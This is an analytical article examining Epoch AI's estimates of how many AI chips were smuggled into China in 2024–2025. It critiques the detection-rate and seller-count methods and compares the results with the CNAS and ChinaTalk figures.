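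The estimate of chips leaving lawful channels starts from a list of allegations that adds up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Super Micro case accounts for about 141,000 of these and the Megaspeed case for about 111,000, together 89% of the total. Two smaller entries, worth $250 million and $140 million, probably both describe the Singapore fraud case, since they add up to the $390 million at which Grunewald and Fist value its servers.

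Epoch AI then reduces the total, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of the Super Micro servers were diverted, and anywhere from none to all 50,000 of Megaspeed's missing chips. It also takes off around 20% for inaccurate reporting. Finally, it divides by the detection rate, the share of all diversion that has come to public notice:

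total = allegations × share that is true ÷ detection rate

Using the middle of each range gives a rough estimate. Three-quarters of the Super Micro figure, half of the Megaspeed figure and all of the other cases come to about 191,000, and subtracting 20% leaves 153,000.

| Assumed detection rate | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

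Epoch AI's full simulation for this half of the work has a median of about 530,000 and a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million, close to the spread in the table. Nearly all of the uncertainty therefore comes from the detection rate, the input with the least evidence. The study uses a median detection rate of about 25%, influenced by estimates that authorities detect 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. It gives the 90% range as 10–80% in the main text and 10–60% in a note. The discrepancy mostly affects the low end of the estimate, which is 190,000 with 80% detection and 255,000 with 60%.

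The assumed detection rate should arguably be higher for chip smuggling than for drug smuggling. When investigators catch a repeat chip smuggler, invoices and messages can reveal years of past sales, whereas authorities may seize a package of drugs without learning about earlier ones. Auditors can estimate tax evasion by sampling returns at random, but nobody has audited a random sample of server importers.

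Because the method relies on two cases, its estimate can change sharply with new evidence about either one, even if the number of diverted chips stays the same. Without the Super Micro indictment, the rough calculation at a 25% detection rate would have given about 275,000 instead of 610,000. Had Epoch AI done the work a few months earlier, it might have assumed a lower detection rate, but it would have had little evidence for that choice. If Megaspeed's promised census found every chip in South-East Asia, the total would fall to around 435,000.

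New cases can slowly test the detection rate. Constantin reports that in October 2026 prosecutors charged a California man with sending $300 million of AI servers to China. At the Super Micro price of about $18,000 per H100-equivalent, that is roughly 17,000 H100-equivalents. If those shipments took place before 2026, they would add 6% to Epoch AI's list. A detection rate of 25% implies that for every diverted chip correctly listed, three were still undiscovered in April 2026. Many more such cases would therefore have to exist, although they might never become public.

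The overlap between two lists can sometimes be used to estimate a detection rate. Suppose reporters know of 10 smuggling networks, prosecutors know of 8, and 2 are on both lists. Prosecutors have then found a fifth of the reporters' networks. If they have found the same share of all networks, there are about 40. Nobody can do this properly for AI chips yet, because reporters' sources go by names such as "William" and "Mike", so it is unclear whether the same people appear in court records. Large networks are also easier for both groups to find, which would make the estimated total too low.

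### The estimate from sellers

Epoch AI's other estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells, then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports, so it doesn't need a detection rate for smugglers. For 2024, it assumes 38 to 150 sellers, based on counts in press reports, and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller per year. The middle of those ranges is about 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips. Epoch AI thinks about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which raises the estimate to about 145,000.

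The range for sales per seller is so wide that a few large traders could dominate the result. One distributor reportedly sold nearly $400 million of chips in a few months of 2025, and Epoch AI raised its upper limit for that period to allow for sellers this large. Over both years, this method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents and a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

How closely the two methods agree depends on the detection rate chosen for the rough calculation. Both should measure the same thing, because every smuggled chip has to leave a lawful supply chain and reach a user in China, and it is encouraging that the rough calculation's 530,000 is close to the sellers' figure of 700,000. But at a detection rate of 50%, which is also reasonable, the rough calculation would give about 305,000, less than half the sellers' figure.

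Combining the two estimates also made the result look more precise. The combined range of 290,000 to 1.6 million starts higher than either estimate's own range, because Epoch AI averaged random draws from the two simulations and an unusually low draw from one was usually averaged with an ordinary draw from the other. This method is reasonable if the two estimates' errors are independent, but they are only partly so, because five of the reported cases are on both lists and the Super Micro servers may be among those that the Financial Times found on sale. An analyst who thought only one of the estimates was right, but didn't know which, would get a range of roughly 200,000 to 2 million.

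### CNAS and ChinaTalk

Two earlier estimates are lower. Grunewald and Fist's CNAS study put the median for 2024 at about 140,000 chips. The newsletter ChinaTalk then used that work as the starting point for an estimate of 2025. Epoch AI's comparison gives these medians:

| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 | Uses CNAS | 169,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | Not covered | 216,000 | 280,000 |
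| H100-equivalents, 2024 | 103,000 | Uses CNAS | 159,000 |
| H100-equivalents, 2025 | Not covered | 312,000 | 480,000 |

Epoch AI estimates a total of 660,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025, compared with a median of 452,000 when it combines the CNAS and ChinaTalk figures. Its total is 47% higher in computing capacity but only 23% higher in number of chips, so much of the disagreement is about which types of chips people smuggled. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes more H100s and H200s and fewer A100s than CNAS did. For 2025, it assumes that about half the chips were Blackwells, partly because of the Super Micro indictment and the reports about Megaspeed.

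Epoch AI notes that each median falls well within the other estimates' ranges, but that is easy to achieve when the CNAS range for 2024 runs from 17,000 to 772,000 chips. The three estimates are also far from independent. ChinaTalk built on CNAS, and Epoch AI took its approach to sellers from CNAS, including the range for chips per seller. All three draw on the same few newspaper investigations, so if the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times overcounted sellers in 2024, all three estimates would be too high.

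Grunewald and Fist say that six news outlets independently reported large-scale smuggling. The reporters may have worked separately, but they interviewed people in the same market, and two of them could have met the same broker. Epoch AI's list of court cases is probably the most independent part of its work, since CNAS didn't have most of those cases.

The estimates have also risen quickly. In October 2023, Grunewald and Fist estimated a 50% chance that smugglers would move more than 12,500 chips in 2024. Their later median estimate for the same year was 11 times as high. They made the first estimate before most of the evidence existed, and they had expected a concerted smuggling effort to be smaller than the one reporters later described. The later estimate is better supported, but they still describe it as a distribution of possible outcomes, not a sum of confirmed cases.

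The estimates matter because they differ widely on how much Chinese AI depends on smuggled chips. At Epoch AI's median, smuggled chips would be about a third of China's total computing capacity at the end of 2025. At the top of its range they would be more than half, and at the bottom a useful supplement to chips that China bought lawfully or made itself. CNAS estimated that smuggled chips made up between 1% and 40% of the AI training capacity China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10%.
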